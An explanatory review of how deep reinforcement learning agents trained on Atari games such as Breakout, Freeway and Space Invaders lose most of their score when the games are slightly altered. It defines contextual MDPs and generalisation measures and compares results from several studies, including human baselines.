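# Why game-playing reinforcement learning agents fail when a game is slightly changed, and whether schema networks and object-based designs fix it

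## What counts as a small change to a game, and what does coping with it require?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Video games suit it well because they keep score automatically, and the most widely used test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games. By 2020, agents built on deep neural networks had beaten the human reference scores on all the Atari games that researchers usually test. Many such agents fail when someone changes a game slightly after training. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) proposes one remedy, the Schema Network, which was developed at the company Vicarious and learns cause-and-effect rules about objects. How well any remedy works depends on the kind of change, and the game Breakout can illustrate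 the different kinds.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks above. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. The player loses one of five lives when the ball drops past the paddle. Good players open a hole in the wall so that the ball can get behind it and clear bricks without their help. DQN, the agent that made deep reinforcement learning famous in 2015, scored 401.2, compared with 31.8 for a human, according to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a set of notes on the original paper.

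Kansky and colleagues raised the paddle by a few pixels and tested A3C, a leading agent of the time, which averaged 0.60 points an episode. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had trained the agent on only 200,000 frames and list no score for it on the unaltered game, so we can't tell how much the change hurt its play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a different change. An agent of a common type called PPO scored 391 on ordinary Breakout, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were coloured red.

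### Breakout as a decision process

Researchers describe a game like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the game is in a state, s, which consists of the paddle's position, the ball's position and velocity, the bricks still standing, and the lives left. The agent takes an action, a, such as moving left. A transition function, p(s′|s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state, s′, so it contains the game's physics, such as balls bouncing off paddles. A reward function gives the points earned at that step. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the game's history doesn't help predict what happens next.

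A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. At 0.99, a point earned fifty steps later counts for about 0.6 as much.

A single screen image can leave out part of the game's state. One frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Atari agents therefore usually receive the last four frames together, which is enough to recover the ball's motion. When the agent's observations leave out relevant information, the problem is a partially observable MDP.

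### How an agent picks its next move

A model-free agent learns a policy, or the value of each action, without learning to predict the next screen. DQN (deep Q-network) learns values. Its network takes in the stacked frames and outputs an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return if the agent takes a given action and plays well afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. During training, each estimate moves towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If "left" has a value of 2.0, brings no immediate reward and leads to a screen whose best action is worth 3.0, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97, and training raises the 2.0. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learn the policy directly. Their networks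 have two outputs: the actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates the return. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. A3C pools experience from several copies of the game running at once, while PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. In all three methods, the trained network goes from pixels to an action in one pass.

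A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action, and uses it to compare possible futures. Before moving the paddle, it can run the model on "left, left, stay" and on "right, right, stay", add up the predicted rewards for each, take the first action of the better sequence, and plan again when the next frame arrives. The Schema Network also plans during play, tracing a route back from a reachable reward to the actions that produce it. Some model-based agents do not plan during play. Dreamer, for example, uses its world model to generate simulated games, trains a policy on them, and then acts from that policy. An accurate model is little help to such an agent in an altered game unless training resumes.

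### Families of games and scores across them

Describing a game as "the same game, slightly changed" requires a family of games to which both versions belong. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual MDP, a collection of MDPs that share their actions and differ in a setting called the context. The context stays fixed throughout an episode and can determine the starting state, the transition function, the rewards and how the state appears on screen. In Breakout, it might include the paddle's height, the ball's colour, the strength of gravity and the value of a red brick. Researchers ordinarily train and test Atari agents on one context, but to test generalisation they train on some contexts and hold others back for testing.

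This definition doesn't specify how alike the members of a family must be, and it is easy to invent families in which experience with some members is useless for the rest. "Small" therefore has no formal meaning here. Sometimes the way the games were made limits how much their versions differ. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested agents on alternative modes built in by the games' original designers, which could not differ much because the console's hardware was so limited. Otherwise, whether a change is small is a judgement, and the obvious ways of measuring it give conflicting answers. Raising the paddle changes a few pixels and leaves the aim of the game the same. Deducting a point for every brick hit need not change the playing field at all, but it makes what was good play bad.

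The generalisation gap measures what an agent loses between the two sets of contexts:

gap = average score on training versions − average score on held-out versions

For the PPO agent facing the red paddle and ball, the gap is 391 − 4 = 387. The same agent scored 413 when Blüml and colleagues coloured only the bricks red, a gap of −22. The gap can be misleading. An agent that moves at random scores about equally badly on every version, so its gap is close to zero. The held-out version may also be easier or harder for any player. For example, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a rebuilt and editable set of Atari games, offers Breakout with a paddle of size 40 and with one of size 4. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents first by their score on the held-out versions and using the gap as a supplement.

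Raw points also mean different things in different games. The human-normalised score puts them on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random play) ÷ |human − random play|

Suppose random play in Breakout earns 2 points, a human reference player 32 and the agent 392. The agent's normalised score is its margin over random play divided by the human's margin, or 390 ÷ 30 = 13. If the agent earns only 5 points on an altered version, and random play still earns 2 there, its normalised score falls to 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1, a tenth of the way from random to human. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about DQN, expresses the same quantity as a percentage, with a professional games tester at 100%. The choice of person matters because a casual player would give a much lower reference score. The version that person played also matters, since the 0.1 here compares the agent on the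 altered game with a human on the original.

### Four kinds of change

Kirk and colleagues classify differences between contexts by which part of the MDP varies. In plainer terms, the four kinds are changes in appearance, layout, dynamics and reward. The Breakout examples below come from Kansky and colleagues, Delfosse and colleagues, and *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier toolkit for altering Atari games.

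| Kind of change | What differs | Breakout examples |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | How the state looks on screen | A red paddle; one row of bricks in a new colour |
| Layout | Where objects start | A raised paddle; a wall in the middle of the screen |
| Dynamics | The transition function | A ball that drifts to the right; gravity |
| Reward | The reward function | Bricks of certain colours that cost a point |

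The categories in the table are not always clear-cut. By the definitions here, the Breakout version called Random Target changes the dynamics, although Kansky and colleagues count it among those that keep them. In it, hitting one brick destroys a whole group, which then reappears somewhere else at random, and neither happens in ordinary Breakout. The classification also depends on what the agent trained on. The same team tested agents on a screen with rewarding bricks on one half and penalising bricks on the other. That would be a change of reward for an agent trained on ordinary Breakout, but these agents had already trained with both kinds of brick in random positions, so only the layout was new to them.

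Recolouring the paddle doesn't change the game's states, rules or rewards. The best action in each situation stays the same, and the agent only needs to recognise the situation in its new colours. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, base a rule for designing tests on this idea: there should be a single policy that is best on every training and test version. New textures satisfy the rule if the picture still contains the information the agent needs. One of Breakout's built-in modes removes some of that information by hiding the bricks until the ball hits them, so an agent without memory cannot know which parts of the wall it has already cleared.

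Raising the paddle changes its position but not the rules of the game. A ball falling at 45 degrees moves one pixel sideways for each pixel it drops, so a paddle four pixels higher meets the ball four pixels to one side of the old landing point. Adding a wall in the middle of the screen makes the game harder because the player must aim around it. An agent that accurately models the game in terms of objects and how they touch can plan the new shots. A model-free agent needs a policy that already gives sensible actions for arrangements it has never encountered. Such a policy can exist without breaking Irpan and Song's rule, because the wall is visible and one policy could aim straight when it is absent and around it when it is present. But an agent trained only on ordinary Breakout has no chance to learn to aim around a wall.

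When a game's dynamics change, even a perfect model of the old game is wrong. Suppose the ball now drifts one pixel to the right at every step and takes 40 steps to come down. A model without drift predicts a landing point 40 pixels too far left. An agent that replans at every step may still catch the ball, because its error shrinks to ten pixels when the ball is ten steps away. Whether it succeeds depends on the paddle's speed and width. But more planning with the old model will not remove the error, so the agent needs some way to detect the new rule.

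Often a single observation is not enough for that. Irpan and Song give the example of simulated robots that observe only the positions and velocities of their joints. These readings can be identical under low and high gravity even when the best actions differ, so no policy that uses only the current reading can be best under both. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies problems like this, in which gravity or friction varies, the reward function is fixed and the context is hidden from the agent. Adding the hidden setting to the agent's input is simple but seldom practical. Alternatively, the policy can take in a history of observations and actions, from which it can infer the strength of gravity. Irpan and Song cite an experiment in which a network with memory, trained under many different physical settings, learned to encode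 the current setting in its internal state. Training under a single gravity would not have rewarded the network for tracking it.

When rewards change, an agent whose model predicts every bounce correctly can still steer the ball into the wrong bricks. If hitting a red brick used to earn a point and now loses one, the agent can't discover the change by looking at the bricks more carefully. It needs a description of the new goal, or it has to hit a red brick and register the loss. Some reward changes matter less than they appear to, because Atari training commonly clips each reward to −1, 0 or +1. If a brick's value rises from one point to seven, the learning algorithm still receives +1.

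Of the four kinds of change, test suites cover starting state and appearance more often than reward and dynamics. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies dynamics alone, and none varies reward alone. Their explanation is that rearranging or repainting objects takes less engineering than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

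### With or without further training

Zero-shot generalisation is performance on a variation with no further training on it. Fine-tuning continues training on the new version from the weights the network already has. Training from scratch discards those weights, so it measures what the algorithm can achieve by learning the variation alone. On Breakout with hidden bricks, Farebrother and colleagues found that a DQN agent trained for 50 million frames on the ordinary game averaged 43.4 points zero-shot. Agents trained for 50 million frames on the hidden-brick version averaged 67.6, with a wide spread across five runs.

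An agent given "no further training" can still adjust during play. Under the definition that Kirk and colleagues use, a policy may draw on everything that has happened since the episode began, so an agent that works out the drift from the first few bounces and compensates is generalising zero-shot. It may not practise on the new version over several episodes first. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that, for certain families of contextual MDPs, no zero-shot learner can find the best policy for each member, whereas learners allowed a little experience of the new member can.

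## How did trained agents do in the first tests on altered games?

Between 2018 and 2022, several teams trained agents on one version of a game and tested them on slightly different ones without further training. Scores usually fell, sometimes to zero. But some skill carried over, and several of the altered games were harder than the originals, so we can't conclude much from the size of a drop without knowing what changed.

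### Shapes in the background of Breakout

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, made some of the smallest changes. They trained A3C on Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored about 300 points, and then drew shapes in the background without changing the rules for the ball, paddle or bricks.

| Shape added | Score (302 before the change) |
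|---|---|
| A brick-sized rectangle in a fixed place | 3 |
| A square that moves among three places, every 1,000 steps | 0 |
| Green lines of different sizes | 2 |
| Diagonal lines on the left of the screen | 0 |

Each score comes from one test game, but a fall from 302 to 3 is too large to be luck. The green lines hide part of the ball in some frames, which removes a little information, but the other shapes add no obvious difficulty for a player. The policy still scored 300 or more on all four versions when a second network redrew each frame to look like ordinary Breakout. So the agent had a good response to each situation but didn't recognise the situation once a shape appeared in the picture.

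Gamrian and Goldberg found the same collapse in Road Fighter, a Nintendo racing game. They trained an agent with A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update in step, until it passed 10,000 points on the first level. The agent scored 0 on each of the other three levels. This is weaker evidence about the policy because the later levels change more than the graphics. The road is very narrow on level 3 and turns suddenly on level 4, and Gamrian and Goldberg thought even a human might need extra practice to handle this.

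### The modes that came with the games

Researchers who design the changes themselves may end up choosing ones that happen to break their agents. Farebrother and colleagues avoided this by using the games' built-in modes, which were made to entertain people. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games and tested it on nine other modes, averaging 100 episodes for each of five trained agents.

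Besides Breakout, the tests used Freeway, Space Invaders and HERO. In Freeway, a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic and scores a point per crossing. In Space Invaders, a cannon behind shields shoots at approaching aliens. In HERO, a rescuer works through a maze of caves to reach a trapped miner. The table below also gives scores for a baseline called Best Action, which appears to repeat whichever single action does best.

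| Game and change | Default mode | Altered mode, zero-shot | Best Action on altered mode | Trained from scratch on altered mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, vehicles change speed (m4d0) | 31.4 | 15.8 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles (m1d0) | 31.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, the same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start (m1d1) | 31.4 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| HERO, starting at level 5 (m1d0) | 9,034.4 | 82.1 | 75.8 | 1,425.2 |
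| HERO, starting at level 10 (m2d0) | 9,034.4 | 33.9 | 12.0 | 326.1 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks (m12d0) | 72.5 | 43.4 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields (m1d0) | 698.8 | 258.9 | 192.6 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider cannon (m1d1) | 698.8 | 140.4 | 180.9 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens (m9d0) | 698.8 | 179.0 | 174.6 | 518.0 |

Skill clearly carried over in two of the nine modes. The Breakout agent scored more than twenty times as much as the baseline, an agent that ignores the screen, when bricks were hidden, and the Freeway agent scored about twice as much as the baseline when car speeds changed. In HERO and Space Invaders, the trained policy did about as well as the baseline. Its apparent lead in Space Invaders with moving shields, 258.9 against 192.6, is smaller than the spread between runs. In Freeway with heavy traffic, the policy did worse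 than the baseline, which scored 5.0 there and 23.0 on the default mode. The baseline presumably scores by walking the chicken straight up the screen.

Several of these modes are much harder than the default games. DQN agents trained on ordinary HERO usually reach level 3 and sometimes level 4, so a game that begins at level 5 starts them in caves they have never reached. In the hardest Freeway mode, agents trained on it for 50 million frames scored nothing, so we can learn little about the transferred policy from its zero-shot score of 0.1. Space Invaders with moving shields is a much better test. Agents trained on that mode scored slightly more than agents trained and tested on the default. The moving shields therefore did not make the game harder for DQN to learn, but the transferred agent still lost 440 points.

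Farebrother and colleagues also tested saved copies of the network every 500,000 frames. In the two Freeway modes with heavy traffic, the zero-shot score rose early in training, then fell as training on the default mode continued. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network learns details that hold only in its training version. Standard regularisation methods reduced the overfitting. The other games didn't show this pattern as clearly.

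Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, extended the approach to every mode of three games, 72 versions in all. They trained Rainbow-IQN, a stronger descendant of DQN, separately on each version for 200 million steps. Then, on each version, they compared the agent trained on the default game with the agents trained on that version.

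| Game and change | Trained on default | Trained on this version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, a collision sends the chicken back to the kerb | 33.1 | 33.1 | 100% |
| Freeway, vehicles change speed | 18.3 | 33.3 | 55% |
| Freeway, denser traffic | 0.4 | 25.8 | 1% |
| Breakout, a race against the clock | 116.9 | 71.9 | 163% |
| Breakout, the ball passes through bricks | 316.5 | 386.3 | 82% |
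| Breakout, hidden bricks | 22.0 | 247.0 | 9% |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 427.3 | 1,656.2 | 26% |
| Space Invaders, a wider cannon | 105.9 | 1,939.0 | 5% |

A good deal of zero-shot transfer occurs, but it is very uneven. A harsher penalty for collisions did not hurt the Freeway agent's performance, perhaps because it already avoided most vehicles, but it made almost no crossings when traffic density rose by one step. In timed Breakout, the ball moves exactly as it does in the ordinary game, but agents trained on the timed version learned it poorly, which surprised Rusu and colleagues. Their low scores partly explain the default-trained agent's ratio of 163%. In the version where the ball passes through bricks, points come so quickly that the default-trained agent scored more than the 264.6 it earned on ordinary Breakout, but it still scored less than agents trained on that version.

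The two studies got different results with hidden bricks. Farebrother and colleagues' agent dropped from 72.5 points to 43.4, while Rusu and colleagues' agent, which was far better at ordinary Breakout, dropped from 264.6 to 22.0. The second agent's larger drop would fit the idea that longer training makes an agent more specialised, but the studies also used different algorithms, networks and settings, any of which might be responsible.

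Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to find out which changes mattered most. For each feature of a game's design, this method computes F, the ratio of the variation in score associated with that feature to the variation among agents on the same version. A large F means that chance differences between agents are unlikely to explain the effect. For zero-shot scores, the largest values were 1,524 for traffic density in Freeway, 477 for the choice of rules in Breakout and 319 for the wider cannon in Space Invaders. Zigzagging bombs in Space Invaders had no significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. The team kept only the three best agents from each search over training settings, which probably narrowed the spread within a version and inflated F.

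They also found significant interactions in all three games, meaning that the effect of one change depends on which others are present, and they attribute the poor scores on heavily modified versions to these interactions. The scores allow a simpler explanation. The default-trained agent earned 2,168 points on ordinary Space Invaders. Moving shields alone lowered its score by 1,740 points, and faster bombs alone lowered it by 1,908. Together they lowered it by 2,078, less than the sum of their separate effects, because the agent had only 2,168 points to lose. An analysis of raw points counts that shortfall as an interaction, even though it doesn't show that the changes made each other more harmful.

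In 2026, Delfosse and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained PPO on 15 rebuilt Atari games and tested it on modified versions without further training. Scores mostly fell and rarely improved.

### Positions that normal play cannot reach

An altered mode usually changes several things at once. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted finer control, so they built an adjustable copy of Amidar. In this game, which resembles Pac-Man, the player walks along a grid of line segments, earns points the first time it covers each one, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. They trained an improved form of DQN on the ordinary board and then tested it from positions of three kinds, defined relative to the trained policy π:

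- **On-policy states** are those the agent meets with more than some small probability α when it follows π from the usual start.
- **Off-policy states** are those that some other way of playing would reach with more than that probability, but π does not.
- **Unreachable states** are legal positions that no way of playing reaches from the usual start, such as a board with one segment already filled before the first move.

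An ordinary test score covers only on-policy states, which the agent reaches by following its own policy. Good play from off-policy states is better evidence of generalisation, but the agent may have visited those states while exploring during training and memorised what to do in them. Witty and colleagues therefore regard unreachable states, which the agent cannot have visited during training, as the real test.

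The researchers produced off-policy states by giving the agent control partway through games begun by people or other agents, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game. They produced unreachable states by changing the board before play in five ways: filling one to four segments, adding a segment, moving the player's starting place, shifting one enemy along its path, or removing one to four enemies.

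In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the board closer to completion. Filled segments and new starting positions hurt performance the most overall. On those boards the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without covering any segment. Games that started from unreachable states were consistently shorter than games that started from off-policy states.

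Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each kind of altered board to check whether the boards were simply harder. The new agents earned 94% of the baseline agent's reward on boards with an added segment, 90% with new starting places, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy. DQN could therefore learn to play well on boards where the original agent froze. The new agents earned only 14% on boards with enemies removed, which is odd because fewer enemies should help. Perhaps training went badly there for some other reason.

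They also compared the agent's predictions with what it went on to earn:

value estimate error = predicted return − return actually obtained

Comparing an agent's predicted return with its actual return helps to distinguish misjudged positions from hopeless ones, because an agent that evaluates a hopeless position correctly will predict a low return. On the ordinary board, the prediction errors were small and as likely to be too high as too low. The agent always overestimated its return from off-policy and unreachable states, and the conditions with the largest errors also had the lowest rewards.

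The game was deterministic and always began from the same position, so the agent could do well by learning a single route, which made it more likely to fail on altered boards. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, reward almost doubled on all five kinds of altered board. But a memorised route can't fully explain the failures in other studies. Farebrother and colleagues, and Rusu and colleagues, made the console repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, which would disrupt any fixed sequence of moves, and their agents still lost most of their score on many modes.

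### Changed physics

All of these agents worked from images. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) instead used six simulated control tasks in which the agent receives the state as numbers, so difficulty in reading a picture cannot explain a failure. In one task, CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. In another, Hopper, it must walk a one-legged robot 20 metres.

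The tests varied quantities such as force, mass, length and friction. Each task had a default version with fixed values, a random version that drew new values for every episode from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version that drew them from just outside that range. For example, Hopper's motor power was 0.75 in the default version, between 0.60 and 0.90 in the random version, and either between 0.40 and 0.60 or between 0.90 and 1.10 in the extreme version.

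Packer and colleagues measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached its goal. Their "interpolation" score is the success rate of agents that both trained and were tested on the random version. Their "extrapolation" score combines the three cases in which the test values lay outside the training values:

extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

DR is the success rate of agents trained on the default version and tested on the random one, and E stands for extreme. If the three rates were 80%, 40% and 20%, the extrapolation score would be 40%.

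Across the six tasks, PPO succeeded 78% of the time when it trained and played on the default version, 71% for interpolation and 48% for extrapolation. Results varied widely between tasks. On CartPole, A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 94% for extrapolation, while on Hopper, PPO fell from 86% on the default version to 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation.

The drop in performance is partly due to the study's design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on default values would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one. We therefore can't use the study to judge how fragile agents are in general. It does show that an agent can fail under new physics even when it receives exact positions and speeds, a problem that better vision would not solve.

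Two methods designed to improve generalisation helped little overall. EPOpt, which concentrates training on the settings where the agent scores worst, raised PPO's extrapolation from 48% to 59% but mostly failed to learn when combined with A2C. RL², which uses a network with memory to work out the current settings during play, often failed even on the default tasks.

Such changes happen by accident on real machines. In *Physical Atari* (2026), agents learned six games on one robot body, and every policy scored worse on a different body. A tiny timing mismatch severely hurt performance in Pong.

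### Learning the new version from the old weights

Gamrian and Goldberg found that agents already trained on Breakout learned altered versions no faster than networks trained from scratch, and sometimes more slowly. This held whether they retrained the whole network, retrained only some layers, or restarted some layers from random values, with 60 million frames for each method. With the added rectangle, networks trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while those that started from trained weights struggled to pass 200.

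Farebrother and colleagues got better results. After 50 million frames on each new mode, networks that started from the default-mode weights outscored networks trained from scratch on seven of the nine modes, though only narrowly in Breakout, and scored lower in both HERO modes. On Space Invaders with moving shields, they scored 926.1 against 753.6. But networks trained from scratch on that mode for 100 million frames reached 979.7, so training on the default game helped slightly less than the same number of extra frames on the new mode. The Breakout agent's score on hidden bricks fell to 11.5 after 10 million frames of further training, then rose to 69.1 after 50 million.

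Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned agents for only 10 million steps, a twentieth of the original training. In most of the game versions they tested, the fine-tuned agent beat both the untouched agent and a fresh one trained for the same 10 million steps. On hidden bricks, it scored 70.0 points, against 22.0 for the untouched agent and 6.1 for the fresh one. Transfer may not account for all of the gains in their study, because fine-tuning also raised the score from 2,168 to 33,090 on the default version of Space Invaders, which the agent had already trained on. The original agents evidently still had a lot of room to improve, and the fine-tuning settings may have suited them better.

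These results do not support a general rule about whether old weights help or hurt, but they do show that fine-tuning can make a change look smaller than it was. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports no significant difference between a changed mode and the original games for agents that learn from a set of Atari games and then fine-tune. Without practice on the changed game, Farebrother and colleagues' agents had lost most of their score to changes of this kind.

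### A bad policy or a harder game

When a score falls from 700 to 260, the agent may have learned the original game badly, or the altered game may be harder for any player. The best check in these studies was to train a new agent on the altered version. A high score from that agent shows that the version is playable, but a low score may only mean that training failed, as seems to have happened on the Amidar boards with fewer enemies.

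Even a high score by the fresh agent doesn't prove that the transferred agent should have done better, because the fresh agent has had millions of frames of practice on the new version. It may have learned things that nobody could know when first playing that version, such as the layout of HERO's fifth level. Space Invaders with moving shields is one of the strongest cases against the transferred agent, but a skilled human might also lose points in the first few games. None of these five studies measured how people score on the altered versions. Gamrian and Goldberg plausibly assumed that a few background shapes would not trouble a person, but they did not test this.

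Blüml and colleagues raise this objection to Farebrother and colleagues' results in particular. An agent that learned the original game for the right reasons can still lose points on a harder version because it adapts poorly. Blüml and colleagues argue that researchers can rule this out only with altered games on which people's scores stay the same or go up.

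## Do agents fail even when the altered game is easier, and do people?

When an agent scores lower on an easier version of a game, added difficulty can't be the cause. The drop understates the problem, because a player whose skill had carried over should have scored higher than before. Blüml and colleagues based their 2025 study on this argument. They tested trained agents on changes that should make a game simpler, or at least no harder, and paid people to play many of the same versions as a check.

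### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't openly available, so researchers can't easily rewrite the rules. *HackAtari*, the toolkit behind the study, instead changes numbers in the console's working memory while a game runs. Earlier work had identified which memory cells hold properties such as an object's position or colour. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars travel in columns at the same speed.

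Finding the right memory cell can be tricky. In Pong, two cells hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. To create a "lazy" opponent, the toolkit compares the ball's position at successive steps to find its direction. While the ball travels towards the agent, the toolkit keeps writing the opponent's old position into memory, so the paddle stays where it last hit the ball. The opponent moves again once the agent has returned the shot.

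This method can only change what the game stores in memory. Delfosse and colleagues, who later rebuilt the games from scratch, point out that memory edits mostly disable parts of a game. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her baby while monkeys attack her. Memory edits can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders, because the ladders' positions aren't stored there. This limits a study of simplifications less than it would limit a study of new rules.

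### What happened to the agents

The study covered 32 variations of 17 games. Besides DQN and PPO, the agents included C51, i-DQN and IMPALA. C51 predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, while DQN predicts only the average. i-DQN trains a chain of value networks in which each supplies the target for the next. IMPALA is an actor-critic method designed for training on many machines at once. Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and took most of the others from public collections. Standard training was 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames a second.

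Each agent then played 30 episodes of each version, spread over three random seeds. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that a few unusually high or low scores have little influence.

| Version | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, original | 27 | 32 | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 35 |
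| Freeway, all cars stopped at the edge | 6 | 34 | 0 | 39 | 11 |
| Pong, original | 19 | 5 | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 | −13 | −18 | −15 | 6 |
| Space Invaders, original | 4,173 | – | 3,225 | 1,406 | 11,514 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 1,314 | – | 3,853 | 1,533 | 10,415 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 475 | – | 1,037 | 1,158 | 8,252 |

In Freeway, stopping the traffic makes it safe for the chicken to cross the road, yet three of the five agents never got it across in a typical game. In Pong, four agents went from winning to losing heavily when the opponent was made easier to beat, apparently because they had learned to follow the opponent's paddle more than the ball. DQN's score in Space Invaders fell by more than two-thirds when the shields were shifted by one pixel.

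The agents don't all fail on the same changes. PPO and C51 did better than usual in Freeway when the cars stopped at the edge, so they didn't need moving traffic in order to cross. IMPALA did the reverse, playing well with the ordinary stopped cars and badly with cars at the edge. In the shooting game StarGunner, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stopped moving, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

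To compare losses across games, Blüml and colleagues calculated a performance change, which subtracts the score of random play on each version:

performance change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] ÷ |original − random on original|

When the cars in Freeway were stopped, PPO's lead over random play fell from 31 points to 7.1, a change of (7.1 − 31) ÷ 31, or −77%. Random play scored 0 on the original game and about 0.5 on the altered one. A change of −100% would mean that the agent did no better than random play.

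IMPALA's average stayed above human level, but by this measure it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. An agent that starts far ahead of people can lose most of its points and still beat them. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, for example, IMPALA dropped from 303 points to 76, while the people in the study averaged 10. The ten games appear to include Bowling, where IMPALA scored worse than random play both before and after the change. Its raw score rose from 45 to 62, but the formula counts this as a loss because random play rose more, from 63 to 90. Leaving Bowling out would give a fairer count of nine. The same calculation for PPO gives 13 losses of more than half, or 12 without Bowling.

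It isn't clear why IMPALA held up better than the others. The PPO agents used an image-processing network modelled on IMPALA's, so the network design can't be the whole explanation. The team also had to run IMPALA on a different machine with different software. Its Boxing score was 94, with a confidence interval of 92 to 97, both before and after the two boxers swapped places. This exact match may mean the edit didn't take effect in that run, or someone copied the wrong numbers into the table.

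### The same versions played by people

Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and assigned each of them one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The team excluded people who had technical trouble or had clearly stopped playing. They report 128 remaining participants in one place and 134 in another, or eight or nine per game. The table shows average scores before and after each change.

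| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player becomes a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist, police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling, only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
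| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes in an easier layout | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
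| River Raid, restricted firing | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| StarGunner, no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, all but Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Neither exception is very surprising, because the Bank Heist change leaves fewer banks to rob and adds police cars, and the Ms. Pac-Man change puts players in a maze they haven't practised. If a simplification is a change that doesn't make people do worse, these two don't qualify. PPO scored lower on all of the other 13 games except Bowling.

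PPO outscored the participants on 12 of the 15 original games. On the altered versions, the participants outscored PPO on 12 games, PPO led on two, and they tied on Boxing.

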